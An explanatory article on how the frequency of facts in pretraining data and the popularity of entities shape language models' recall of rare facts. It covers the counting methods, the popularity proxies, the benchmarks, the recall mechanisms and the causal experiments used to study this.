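# Pretraining frequency, entity popularity and the recall of rare facts in language models

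## What are rare facts, and how does a language model recall them?

A rare fact is one that few documents in the training text of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mention. Language models answer questions about famous people and places far more reliably than questions about obscure ones. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, linked this difference to the number of training documents relevant to each question. A wrong answer about an obscure person usually reads as smoothly as a right answer about a famous one, so readers can't easily detect errors from the wording. Some researchers therefore look for signs in the model's internal computations that an answer is false.

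A model picks up most of its facts during pretraining. A training program runs the model over a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For example, if the corpus contains the sentence "Dante was born in Florence", a half-trained model may spread its probability over hundreds of places after "in", and the adjustment shifts a little of it towards Florence. The model stores whatever it keeps of this fact in the same millions or billions of parameters that hold its grammar, not in a separate database.

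*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) shows that language models learn facts from their training text. On LAMA, a test made of fill-in-the-blank facts, a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 40.3% after ordinary training and 3.8% after training on anonymised text.

### Facts as triples

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). A language model is trained on sentences rather than triples, and many different wordings can express the same triple, from "Dante was born in Florence" to "Florence, the poet's birthplace". The notation separates the fact from its wording. It also makes questions easy to produce, since hiding the object turns the triple into "In what city was the poet Dante born?"

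Researchers can also count the documents that mention both the subject and the object of a triple. Kandpal and colleagues treated a document as relevant to the Dante question if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. This proxy has known errors, since a page can mention both without mentioning his birth. An advantage of counting pairs is that it can identify rare facts about famous subjects. Many web pages name Dante, but far fewer name his father-in-law, Manetto Donati.

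### The long tail

People write about some things far more often than others. Under Zipf's law, the classic description of this pattern, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank (*A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, 2026). The second most common word appears half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth appears a hundredth as often. The frequencies of names of people, places and works drop similarly steeply.

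A small calculation shows how steeply mentions fall with rank. In an imaginary corpus of one million entities that follows the law exactly, if the most-mentioned entity has one million mentions, the second has 500,000, the thousandth has 1,000, and the millionth has one. The total is about 14.4 million mentions. The top thousand entities, just 0.1% of all entities, receive 52% of the mentions. The bottom 500,000 share less than 5%, with fewer than two mentions each.

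Real corpora look much the same. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts country names in the pretraining corpus of OLMo-2, an open model whose training text is public. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Even Luxembourg is far from obscure, so Wikipedia is a better guide to rare entities. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) annotates the whole English edition and finds 7.3 million distinct entities. Only about 13,000 of them have more than 1,000 hyperlinks pointing to them, while about 993,000 have exactly one and another 2.2 million have between two and ten.

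Popularity, measured by outside signs of attention such as page views or votes, is distributed in the same way. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ranked film and television titles by their votes on the site IMDb and split the list into three parts, each with a third of the votes. The top part held 767 titles, and the bottom part held more than 7.5 million, or 99.94% of the list. Researchers call the top of such a ranking the head and the rest the long tail, but the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) found no single agreed definition, and its own also includes low-resource languages and events after a model's training ended. Experiments on recall mostly use the narrower sense, the many entities and facts that each appear rarely, because appearances can be counted.

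### Closed-book questions and their scoring

To find out which facts a model has retained, researchers ask it questions without giving it documents or a search engine. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, called this closed-book question answering, after exams in which students must rely on memory. In open-book question answering, the system can look things up, so its score is weaker evidence of what its parameters store.

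The traditional way to mark answers is exact match. A program converts the model's answer and the accepted answers to lower case, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and checks whether the model's answer is identical to any accepted one. For the Dante question, Kandpal and colleagues list Florence, City of Florence and Italy as valid answers. "Florence." therefore passes, "Firenze" fails, and "Italy" passes although it is not a city.

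Exact match is easy to apply, but it marks some correct answers wrong. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 answers that it had marked wrong and judged 40 of them right. Of these, 20 used different phrasing and 20 were correct answers missing from the list. Another 17 of the 150 were answers to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article behind them. Absolute scores from exact match are therefore too low. A comparison between common and rare facts is biased only if these errors are more frequent for one group than the other, which might happen if, for instance, the lists contain fewer spellings of obscure names. Many evaluations now use a second language model to mark answers. Sun and colleagues checked 840 such verdicts by hand and agreed with 98% of them.

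An accuracy figure also combines two different kinds of failure. A model that does not know where someone was born can name the wrong city or decline to answer. Sun and colleagues told the models to reply "unsure" when in doubt and counted correct, wrong and missing answers separately. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 30.9% of the questions right and 19.7% wrong, and left about half unanswered. LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta, got 18.2% right and 80.0% wrong, and almost never declined. Their accuracy differs by 13 points, but a user who believed every answer would be misled four times as often by LLaMA-33B.

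Benchmarks need rules for telling a wrong answer from a refusal. Under the marking instructions of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, a hesitant reply that settles on the right answer is correct, while a reply that offers several candidates and settles on none counts as not attempted. Researchers also define "hallucination" differently. Sun and colleagues apply the word to every wrong or partly wrong answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a wrong but vague answer is marked incorrect and counts as a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false detail. Hallucination rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly.

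### The three steps of recall

When a model answers correctly, the fact has to get from its parameters to its output. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, but the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, change from one question to the next.

Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two updates to the vector:

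new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

The attention update adds information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network) update works on each token's vector separately. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how a fact moves through this machinery. They took about 1,200 incomplete sentences for each of two models, GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters), and disabled parts of the computation to see what broke. Their account has three steps:

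1. Early layers enrich the subject. In "Dante was born in", the vector at "Dante" gathers information associated with the poet, whether or not the sentence calls for it.
2. The relation reaches the last token. The vector at "in" takes up the information that a birthplace should follow.
3. Attention in the upper layers extracts the answer. The last token draws on the enriched subject and pulls out the one attribute that fits the relation, Florence.

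To study the enrichment step, Geva and colleagues translated the subject's vector back into words at each layer and took the 50 with the highest scores. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "quarterback", "NFL" and "retired". In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early MLP updates in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention updates cut it by less than 30%, so the MLP sublayers do most of the enriching in GPT-2.

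The evidence for the other two steps comes from blocking attention. When the last token could not attend to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%. This drop came at earlier layers, which is why the list puts the relation before the extraction. In 68.2% of GPT-2's answers, at least one attention update already had the final answer as its top word. In the subject's own vector, the answer ranked around 1,000 on average, so the attention layers were selecting it from many candidates.

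Later papers often describe recall slightly differently. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) write that early layers build up information about the subject, attention in the middle layers carries that information to the last token, and upper layers extract the answer there. The two accounts agree on the route the information takes but differ on where along it the answer is extracted.

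The roles of attention and MLP layers in recall differ between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran related tests on 17 models. The results for GPT and LLaMA models matched the earlier findings, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more to recall than the MLP layers did. A second limitation, which matters more for rare facts, is that Geva and colleagues analysed only sentences that the model completed correctly. Their three steps therefore describe how the model retrieves a fact it has stored, but not what the same layers do when the fact is missing.

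### Truth probes

Since activations carry so much information about a subject, they may also indicate whether a statement is true. A truth probe is a small classifier trained to detect this. Researchers collect statements labeled true or false, such as "Dante was born in Florence" (true) and "Dante was born in Venice" (false). They run each statement through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer, often at the last token. Then they train the classifier to predict the label from those activations, leaving the language model unchanged. A common variant uses the model's own answers, marked right or wrong, instead of prepared statements.

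The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The score is σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where *h* is the vector of activations, *w* holds the weights, *b* is the constant and σ is the logistic function. Researchers test the trained probe on statements that were not in its training data.

The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If a probe scores three true statements at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones at 0.6 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one true and one false statement. The true statement scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would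 give an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe that scored every true statement above every false one would have an AUROC of 1.

AUROC is more useful than plain accuracy when most answers are wrong, as they tend to be for rare facts. Of the 12,293 answers that Cheang and colleagues collected from LLaMA-3-8B, only 3,506 were correct. A detector that called every answer wrong would be right 71% of the time without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, but its AUROC would be only 0.5.

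A high AUROC doesn't show what the probe has detected. For Dante, a natural explanation is that the model has stored his birthplace, which conflicts with a sentence ending in "Venice". Cheang and colleagues give an example where that explanation doesn't apply. A model with no knowledge of Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". The model has no stored birthplace to compare with Portland, but a probe will still return a score for the sentence. That score could reflect whether the name is familiar to the model, or only how plausible Portland is as a birthplace for anyone.

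## How is the frequency of a fact measured?

Pretraining corpora are too large for anyone to read in full, so researchers estimate how often a fact appears by counting something easier. When the corpus is public, they usually count the documents that mention both the fact's subject and its object. When the corpus is secret, researchers use outside measures of popularity, such as how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page. These measures agree fairly well for famous subjects but much less well for obscure ones.

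### Counting documents with an entity linker

A plain text search for "Dante" would also return pages about the film director Joe Dante, and it would miss pages that call the poet "Alighieri". Kandpal and colleagues therefore used an entity linker, a program that finds names in a text and works out from the surrounding words which person, place or thing each one refers to. Their linker, DBpedia Spotlight, gives each name an identifier from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, or from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They then counted in four steps:

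1. They ran the linker over 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.
2. They built an index that lists, for each entity, the documents that mention it.
3. They ran the linker over each test question together with its accepted answers. The most common entity among the answers became the answer entity. If the question named several entities, they kept the one that shared the most documents with the answer entity.
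4. They counted the documents that appear on both entities' lists.

If the index lists documents 4, 17 and 92 for Dante and documents 17, 50 and 92 for Florence, the co-occurrence count is 2.

Kandpal and colleagues checked how many of these documents are relevant by reading one counted document for each of 300 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The document contained enough information to answer the question in 33% of cases and some relevant information in another 27%. For example, one question names an architect and asks which New York building he designed that was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. A page that credits him with the Chrysler Building but omits the record is only partly relevant.

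The remaining 40% of documents were no help at all, so a count may be about three times the number of documents that state the fact in full. This overcounting matters little when comparing common and rare facts if it is similar for both, but an average over 300 questions can't show whether it is. The check also doesn't measure how often the linker missed documents that state the fact.

Missed documents are a bigger problem for rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with a count of zero because they thought the linker had probably failed. That is reasonable, but it also removes facts that are absent from the corpus. This kind of filter can also remove most of a sample. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) paired facts with different names for their subjects and counted the names in the Pile, a public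 corpus of about 300 billion tokens. They kept a pair only if the linker had found both the subject and that particular name at least once, which left 4,284 of 30,560 pairs (14%).

Counts from different corpora agree closely. For the TriviaQA questions, Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, with the lowest for Wikipedia against two of the web-based collections. A count from a public corpus can therefore substitute for one from a secret corpus, and they did this for OpenAI's GPT-3 by scaling up counts from a smaller open collection. However, most TriviaQA facts have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so the high correlations are weak evidence that two corpora would agree on which of two facts is rarer when both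 facts have only a handful of mentions.

### Searching the text directly

Researchers can now count strings in a corpus without linking entities. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built an index that counts n-grams (sequences of n tokens) of any length in public corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens.

The index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For example, the suffixes of "banana" in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". To count "an", a program looks for the suffixes that begin with it, "ana" and "anana". Sorting puts these next to each other, so the program only has to find the first and the last to get the count, 2. This method works even on a trillion tokens because search time grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens,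 a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average. Building that index took about two days on one machine, and it takes up 7 bytes per token.

Infini-gram can also combine strings with AND, which gives a quick version of the co-occurrence count. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) uses such counts to reward a model for factual sentences, and requires the words of the subject and the object to appear within a fixed distance of each other. This excludes a long page that mentions Dante at the top and Florence at the bottom for an unrelated reason. It also misses passages that name Dante once and then call him "he". The method records a failed search separately from a true count of zero, so a fact with no matches can stay in the data.

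When developers publish the order of the training data as well as the text, researchers can count how often something has appeared by a given point in training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* does this for OLMo-2, counting the mentions of each country up to every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).

String counts have an obvious weakness, which is that different things share names. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team, the Buffalo Bills. Gottesman and colleagues tackled this in LMEnt by marking every mention of an entity in English Wikipedia, using three sources of evidence:

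- **Hyperlinks**, which human editors add, are the most reliable source. But Wikipedia's style rules tell editors to link only the first mention in an article.
- **An entity linker** finds further mentions by name, such as a later "Buffalo".
- **Coreference resolution**, which groups expressions that refer to the same thing, connects "the team" or "their" to the Buffalo Bills.

Gottesman and colleagues then compared this index with string searches on 1,000 entities, using another language model to judge whether each retrieved passage mentioned the entity. LMEnt's precision, the share of retrieved passages that did, stayed above 97%. The precision of an exact-name search, which imitates infini-gram, fell to 84% as it returned more passages. The precision of a search that ignored capitalization and included every known alias fell to 27%. The extra false matches from aliases outweighed any benefit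 from finding more mentions.

The drawback is that annotation takes a lot of computation. Annotating Wikipedia's 3.6 billion tokens took eight high-end graphics processors five days. At that rate, the 7.4 trillion tokens in the training data of the newer OLMo 3 models would take the same processors about 28 years. String counts are still the practical choice for corpora of that size.

Researchers also have to decide what to count. With an index, they can count the documents that contain a fact's subject, its object or both. They can also calculate a conditional frequency, which is the share of documents containing the subject that also contain the object. If 1,000 documents mention Dante and 200 of them also mention Florence, the conditional frequency is 0.2.

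The choice of what to count can determine whether frequency appears to matter. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) compared subject, object and co-occurrence counts with how faithfully a simple linear formula reproduces OLMo 3 7B's step from subject to object. The rank correlation was 0.57 for object counts and 0.46 for co-occurrence counts, but 0.14 for subject counts, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

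### Proxies for a secret corpus

Most leading developers do not publish their training text, so no index can cover it. The most common substitute for a frequency count is the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used page views because they are free to look up, whereas linking entities across billions of tokens takes a lot of computation. OpenAI also had not released GPT-3's corpus. The paper acknowledges that page views change over time and may not match how often people discuss an entity on the web.

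*Wikipedia Page View Reflects Web Search Trend* (2015) found an average correlation of 0.72 between monthly page views and search frequency, for terms with more than 1,000 views a day. But page views measure how much people read about a subject, not how much text about it a pretraining corpus contains. A film actor, for example, can attract a burst of readers for a month while the amount of text about them hardly changes.

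The number of hyperlinks from other Wikipedia articles is closer to a measure of how often people write about an entity, since each link comes from an editor who mentioned it. Editors usually link only the first mention, so the number of links approximates the number of articles that mention the entity, not the number of mentions. Links and page views produce similar rankings. *World Literature According to Wikipedia* (2017) ranked writers by several measures, and incoming links were among those that matched page views best. Article length was among the worst matches for the other rankings, so a long article is a poor sign of a popular writer.

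A third proxy is the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the entity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested it on questions designed to estimate models' undisclosed sizes from what they know. Across 557 questions drawn from Wikidata, the number of editions had a correlation of 0.502 with recognition, roughly the share of models that answered correctly. Li also had English page views for 78 of these questions, and their correlation with recognition was 0.774. When Li used both measures to predict recognition on those 78 questions, the coefficient for language editions fell to almost zero (−0.003).

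Li's explanation is that the number of editions reflects how many languages cover a subject, while English page views are closer to the volume of English discussion, which makes up most of the training text. A town can have short articles in thirty languages but little else written about it in any of them. The result is plausible, but it rests on only 78 questions, most of them in English. For a model trained largely on Chinese text, English page views could be a worse guide than the number of editions.

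Some researchers count database entries instead. Sun and colleagues call this measure density and distinguish it from traffic, such as views and votes. For general knowledge, they counted the DBpedia triples that contain an entity; others count its Wikidata statements. Density is available for nearly everything, but it separates the famous from the obscure less sharply, because one film can have a million times as many votes as another, while the number of kinds of facts to record about an entity varies far less. When Sun and colleagues divided entities into three groups with equal total popularity, the middle group contained 16% of DBpedia's entities with density as the measure, but only 0.05% of film and television titles with votes as the measure.

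### Where page views and corpus counts part

The best test of a proxy is to compare it with counts from an open corpus. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, did this with the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3. They drew 5,000 entities at random from Wikidata for each of five types (people, locations, organisations, works of art and products) and used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States. They counted the occurrences of every remaining name with infini-gram. For each type, they kept the 200 entities with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest, for a total of 2,000.

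They call these counts exposure, and they compared them with page views from July 2015 to December 2024. These are the average rank correlations across the five types:

| Entities | Exposure and page views |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.755 |
| The 1,000 most exposed | 0.408 |
| The 1,000 least exposed | 0.101 |

The first figure, which Mozafari and colleagues take as support for page views as a general proxy, is weaker evidence than it looks because they had removed the middle of the distribution. If page views only separated the 200 most exposed entities of a type from the 200 least exposed, and the order inside each group were random, the rank correlation would still be 0.75. The overall figure therefore shows little more than that page views can tell very famous entities from very obscure ones.

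Among the least exposed entities, page views had almost no correlation with exposure. The correlation was 0.003 for people and −0.022 for locations, and it reached 0.269 only for products. Part of this drop is expected, because any correlation shrinks when the items are all similar. Part may also come from errors in the exposure counts, because an obscure person who shares a name with someone else will seem more exposed than they are. But the counts do contain some signal. When Mozafari and colleagues asked the larger OLMo model which of two obscure entities was more popular, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.308 with exposure, three times the figure for page views.

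The two measures also cover different periods. Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting views at the end of 2024 because the corpus ends there. They give the example of Greenland, which drew much more attention after that date, when it could no longer affect the training text. A researcher who uses today's page views to study an older model will misjudge how often such topics appeared in its training data. Page-view records also begin only in 2015, and much of the text on the web is older.

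When a model's training corpus is secret, researchers can still check page views against the model itself. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured the average log-probability that each of 22 models gave to the tokens of an entity's name, assuming that a familiar name is easier to predict. The rank correlation between this measure and page views averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. However, a name made of ordinary words, like many film titles, may be easy to predict even if the model has never seen the film mentioned.

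### Question sets that cover the long tail

Ordinary question sets are a poor place to study rare facts, because people mostly ask about well-known things. Researchers therefore generate questions from databases, which list obscure entities alongside famous ones. Three such sets appear in much of the research on recall:

| | PopQA | EntityQuestions | Head-to-Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 14,000 | Up to 1,000 for each relation | 18,171 |
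| Source of facts | Wikidata | Wikidata facts with a matching Wikipedia sentence | DBpedia and databases of films, books and research |
| Relations or templates | 16 relations | 24 relations | 423 templates |
| Popularity measure | Monthly page views of the subject | Hyperlinks to the subject, in a separate analysis | Votes, ratings, citations, works written or database triples |

*When Not to Trust Language Models* builds PopQA from triples drawn at random from Wikidata, for relations such as occupation, director and place of birth. It inserts each subject into a handwritten template, such as "In what city was [subject] born?", and accepts every object that Wikidata lists for that subject and relation. Because the sampling does not select for popularity, most of the subjects are obscure. The paper then adds each subject's page views so that other researchers can group the questions as they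 like.

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, built EntityQuestions to test search systems. They wanted every question to be answerable from Wikipedia, so they used only Wikidata triples that an earlier project had matched to a Wikipedia sentence. This excludes facts that are in Wikidata but missing from Wikipedia, which are likely to be among the rarest. They also left out relations with only a few possible answers, such as gender.

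For a separate analysis of three relations, Sciavolino and colleagues sorted the subjects by their number of incoming hyperlinks and divided them into eight groups with equal total links. They sampled the main set at random within each relation, though later descriptions sometimes treat the grouping as part of that sampling. The published questions lack entity identifiers, so the PopQA team had to match subjects by name to add page views. Only 82% of the questions had a subject whose name matched exactly one Wikidata entity.

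Head-to-Tail, by Sun and colleagues, is the only one of the three that samples by popularity. From every template, they wrote equal numbers of questions about head, torso (middle) and tail entities. They removed facts that change over time and, in the film, book and research databases, entities too new to have a settled popularity score. Where names were likely to clash, they added details such as a book's year of publication.

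Equal numbers make the groups easy to compare, but the labels are relative to each database. The head contains 767 titles for film and television, but 1.8 million articles for research. A "head" article can easily be more obscure than a "tail" film, so scores for the same label in different subjects are not for equally rare facts.

### What a subject's popularity leaves out

Page views, links and database entries measure the popularity of an entity, but a model is trained on text in which entities appear only as names. The musician David Guetta, for example, also records as Jack Back. Nishida and colleagues found that Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave Guetta's occupation as DJ but called Jack Back an actor. Popularity measures give both questions the same score because they concern the same person. Models also do worse on names that many people share. Among computer scientists with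 similar citation counts, Li found that models recognised those with common East Asian names 22.6% of the time, against 44.6% for those with unique names.

A bigger problem is that a fact can be rare even when its subject is famous, as with Dante's father-in-law. People mention a well-known bridge thousands of times but rarely give the year it opened. Li compared questions about names with questions about founding or opening years. For entities with articles in one to five language editions, models recognised 30% of the names and 26% of the years. For entities with 16 or more, they recognised 73% of the names but only 47% of the years. Measuring only the subject's popularity would make both kinds of question look equally easy.

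Li also found that, after allowing for the number of language editions, founding years were easier to recall than expected for academic journals and much harder for towns. Citations and catalogues repeat details about journals across the web, whereas a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. Li proposes that recall depends on "effective mention frequency", the number of documents that state the specific fact and tie it to the name in the question. Li infers this from patterns in the models' answers, without counting documents.

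Co-occurrence counts reflect how often a fact appears in the pretraining data more closely than page views do, and Gottesman and colleagues found that they also track accuracy better. But they count pairs of entities without considering the relation between them. Dante was born in Florence and later exiled from it, so (Dante, born in, Florence) and (Dante, exiled from, Florence) have the same count, even if writers mention one more often than the other.

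## How strongly does recall depend on frequency, and is frequency the cause?

Language models answer more questions correctly as the number of relevant training documents grows, but each further gain takes about ten times as many documents. Experiments that delete or add documents show that frequency is at least part of the cause. Frequency predicts a model's average score on a large group of facts much better than it predicts whether the model knows a particular fact.

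### The first measurements

In 2022, two research groups independently measured how recall depends on frequency, one using document counts and the other using page views. Kandpal and colleagues gave models TriviaQA questions, each preceded by four example questions with answers. They grouped the questions by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and measured accuracy in each group. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions that had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. Accuracy also rose with document count for the smaller BLOOM models and for the GPT-Neo models, which are also open.

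BLOOM-176B gained, on average, about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents from 10 to 10,000. If the gain is even, the 90 documents between 10 and 100 raise accuracy as much as the 9,000 between 1,000 and 10,000. This is why researchers compare accuracy with the logarithm of the count. For Pythia-12B, *Beyond Scaling* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a straight line explains 60% of the variation in accuracy when fitted to the logarithm of the co-occurrence count (R² = 0.60), and almost none when fitted to the raw count (R² = 0.00).

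*When Not to Trust Language Models* tested ten models on PopQA. For each relation, it correlated the logarithm of the subject's page views with whether the model answered correctly. The correlation was roughly 0.4 for the strongest model, GPT-3 davinci-003, and roughly 0.1 for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

A correlation as modest as 0.4 is compatible with the steep rise for BLOOM-176B. If half the questions on a test are about rare facts, with 25% answered correctly, and half are about common facts, with 55% answered correctly, the correlation between a question's group and the correctness of its answer is only about 0.31. It is this low because many common facts still get wrong answers and some rare ones get right answers. Averaging over each group removes this variation between questions, so a smooth curve of group averages doesn't mean that a user can rely on a count to judge a particular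 answer.

For some relations, popularity made no difference. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that accuracy on which country a place was in was high for famous and obscure places alike. The paper explains that models can often guess the answer from the name, or give the most common answer, such as "red" when asked for a colour. In EntityQuestions, accuracy on capitals was high for the most and least popular subjects and lower in between. Many of the obscure subjects had names that contained the answer, as in "canton of Marseille-Belsunce", whose capital is Marseille. Correct guesses like these make recall of rare facts look better than it is.

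Later studies found the same dependence in other settings. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared six checkpoints of OLMo and found that frequent facts already had an advantage early in pretraining, and that this advantage grew as training continued. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested recall of scholarly references and found that topic frequency and model size together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models.

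### Deleting documents and training again

These results are all correlations, and rare facts may differ from common ones in other ways that make them hard to recall. To test whether the documents themselves matter, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large public collection of web pages. They then drew 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency group and deleted every C4 document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any selected question, which removed about 30% of the corpus. They trained a second model of the same kind on what was left and asked both models the selected questions.

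The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, and the difference between them was small. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the drop.

The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, because its corpus was smaller. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by scoring only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but shorter training could lower accuracy on those questions too. A better control would be a set of questions whose documents were all still in the corpus. Even so, the shorter training probably explains only a small part of the drop, since they estimate that even five times as much data usually improves accuracy only slightly.

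The experiment has three other limits:

- **It compares many documents with none.** It shows that a model needs relevant documents, but not how much worse it would do with 100 of them instead of 1,000.
- **It says little about rare facts.** The first model already failed on most of them, so deleting their documents could hardly lower its score.
- **The groups are small.** A score of 50% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

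*Rewriting History* (2025) goes further by adding documents as well as removing them, and by checking the model at intermediate points in training. Adding documents relevant to a fact consistently helped models learn it, and removing them consistently hindered learning. But models still failed to learn some facts after the additions, and learned others despite the removals. Frequency therefore changes the chance that a model learns a fact but doesn't determine whether it will. Models may still get some facts right after the removals because the search missed a few relevant documents, or because the model can guess the answer.

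### Are rare questions simply harder?

Another possible explanation is that questions about obscure subjects are harder for anyone. Kandpal and colleagues tested this on questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, that had each been answered by five people. They scored one person's answer against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in models.

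However, these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their scores measure how hard it is to find an answer on a page rather than remember it. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that people did better on rare subjects because the articles are shorter and the questions more often ask for a simple fact. When they gave GPT-Neo models a paragraph containing the answer, the models' accuracy also fell as the document count rose.

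The human comparison rules out the objection that questions about rare facts are confusingly worded, but rare facts could still be harder to memorise for reasons other than frequency, such as unusual names or answers that nothing else in the text would suggest. A fair comparison would test people from memory, but people also hear about famous subjects more often, so they would probably show the same pattern as the models. The retraining experiment is better evidence because it changes the documents while keeping the question the same.

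### Estimating the effect without retraining

Training a large model twice is expensive, so Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate causal effects from existing models. They studied 32 models of the BERT type, an older design that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. They mainly asked whether a model tends to fill the blank with whatever appears most often alongside the subject, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

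Researchers compared pairs of candidate answers for the same sentence. For example, "Safari" appears with "Apple" in 269 sentences of the training text and with "Google" in 256. If co-occurrence drives predictions, the model should favour Apple both in "Safari is a product of" and in sentences with a different meaning, such as "Safari was sold to". The second kind of sentence helps separate the effect of co-occurrence counts from knowledge of the fact.

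A candidate that appears most often with the subject will also tend to have a high count in absolute terms. To separate the two, Elazar and colleagues sorted the counts into five bands, compared candidates within each band and averaged the results:

P(match | do(top)) = Σ P(match | top, *c*) · P(*c*)

Here "match" means that the model predicts the candidate, "top" means that the candidate is the one that co-occurs with the subject most often, and *c* is the band. The symbol "do" marks a hypothetical intervention that puts the candidate at the top. The causal effect is this probability minus the probability for a candidate that is not at the top.

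The effect was 18.5 percentage points for BERT-base and 19.8 for BERT-large. It was under half a point for untrained models with random parameters, as expected if the effect comes from the training text. A hypothetical model that always answered correctly would show an effect of 0.2 points, so knowing the facts would not by itself produce the effect seen in BERT.

The effect varied widely between relations. Across 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points, it was about 58 points for manufacturers and capitals, but 2 points for places of birth and almost zero for occupations. It also varied between model designs. In a RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues trained on the same text as BERT, the overall effect was only 5.8 points. The object's association with the wording of the sentence had a larger effect in that model, 16.6 points.

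These estimates are weaker evidence than retraining. They are correct only if the analysis includes everything that influences both the counts and the predictions, an assumption that Elazar and colleagues call strong and untestable. The estimates support the claim that co-occurrence affects what models say, but they don't measure how much frequency improves recall, because co-occurrence can push a model towards a wrong answer as well as a right one. For example, one of the models completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

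### Pairs or single names?

Most of these studies count documents that mention the subject and the answer together. Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the two must appear together by also counting documents with only the subject and documents with only the answer. Over all questions, accuracy rose with each of the three counts. But among questions whose subject and answer shared fewer than five documents, neither single count correlated with accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues concluded that single counts normally seem to matter only because famous names also appear together more often.

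This fits rare facts about famous subjects, such as the name of Dante's father-in-law. But when there are so few shared documents, models get most questions wrong, which leaves little variation in accuracy for any count to explain. The result is good evidence that a famous subject is not enough for recall, but weaker evidence that single counts have no influence.

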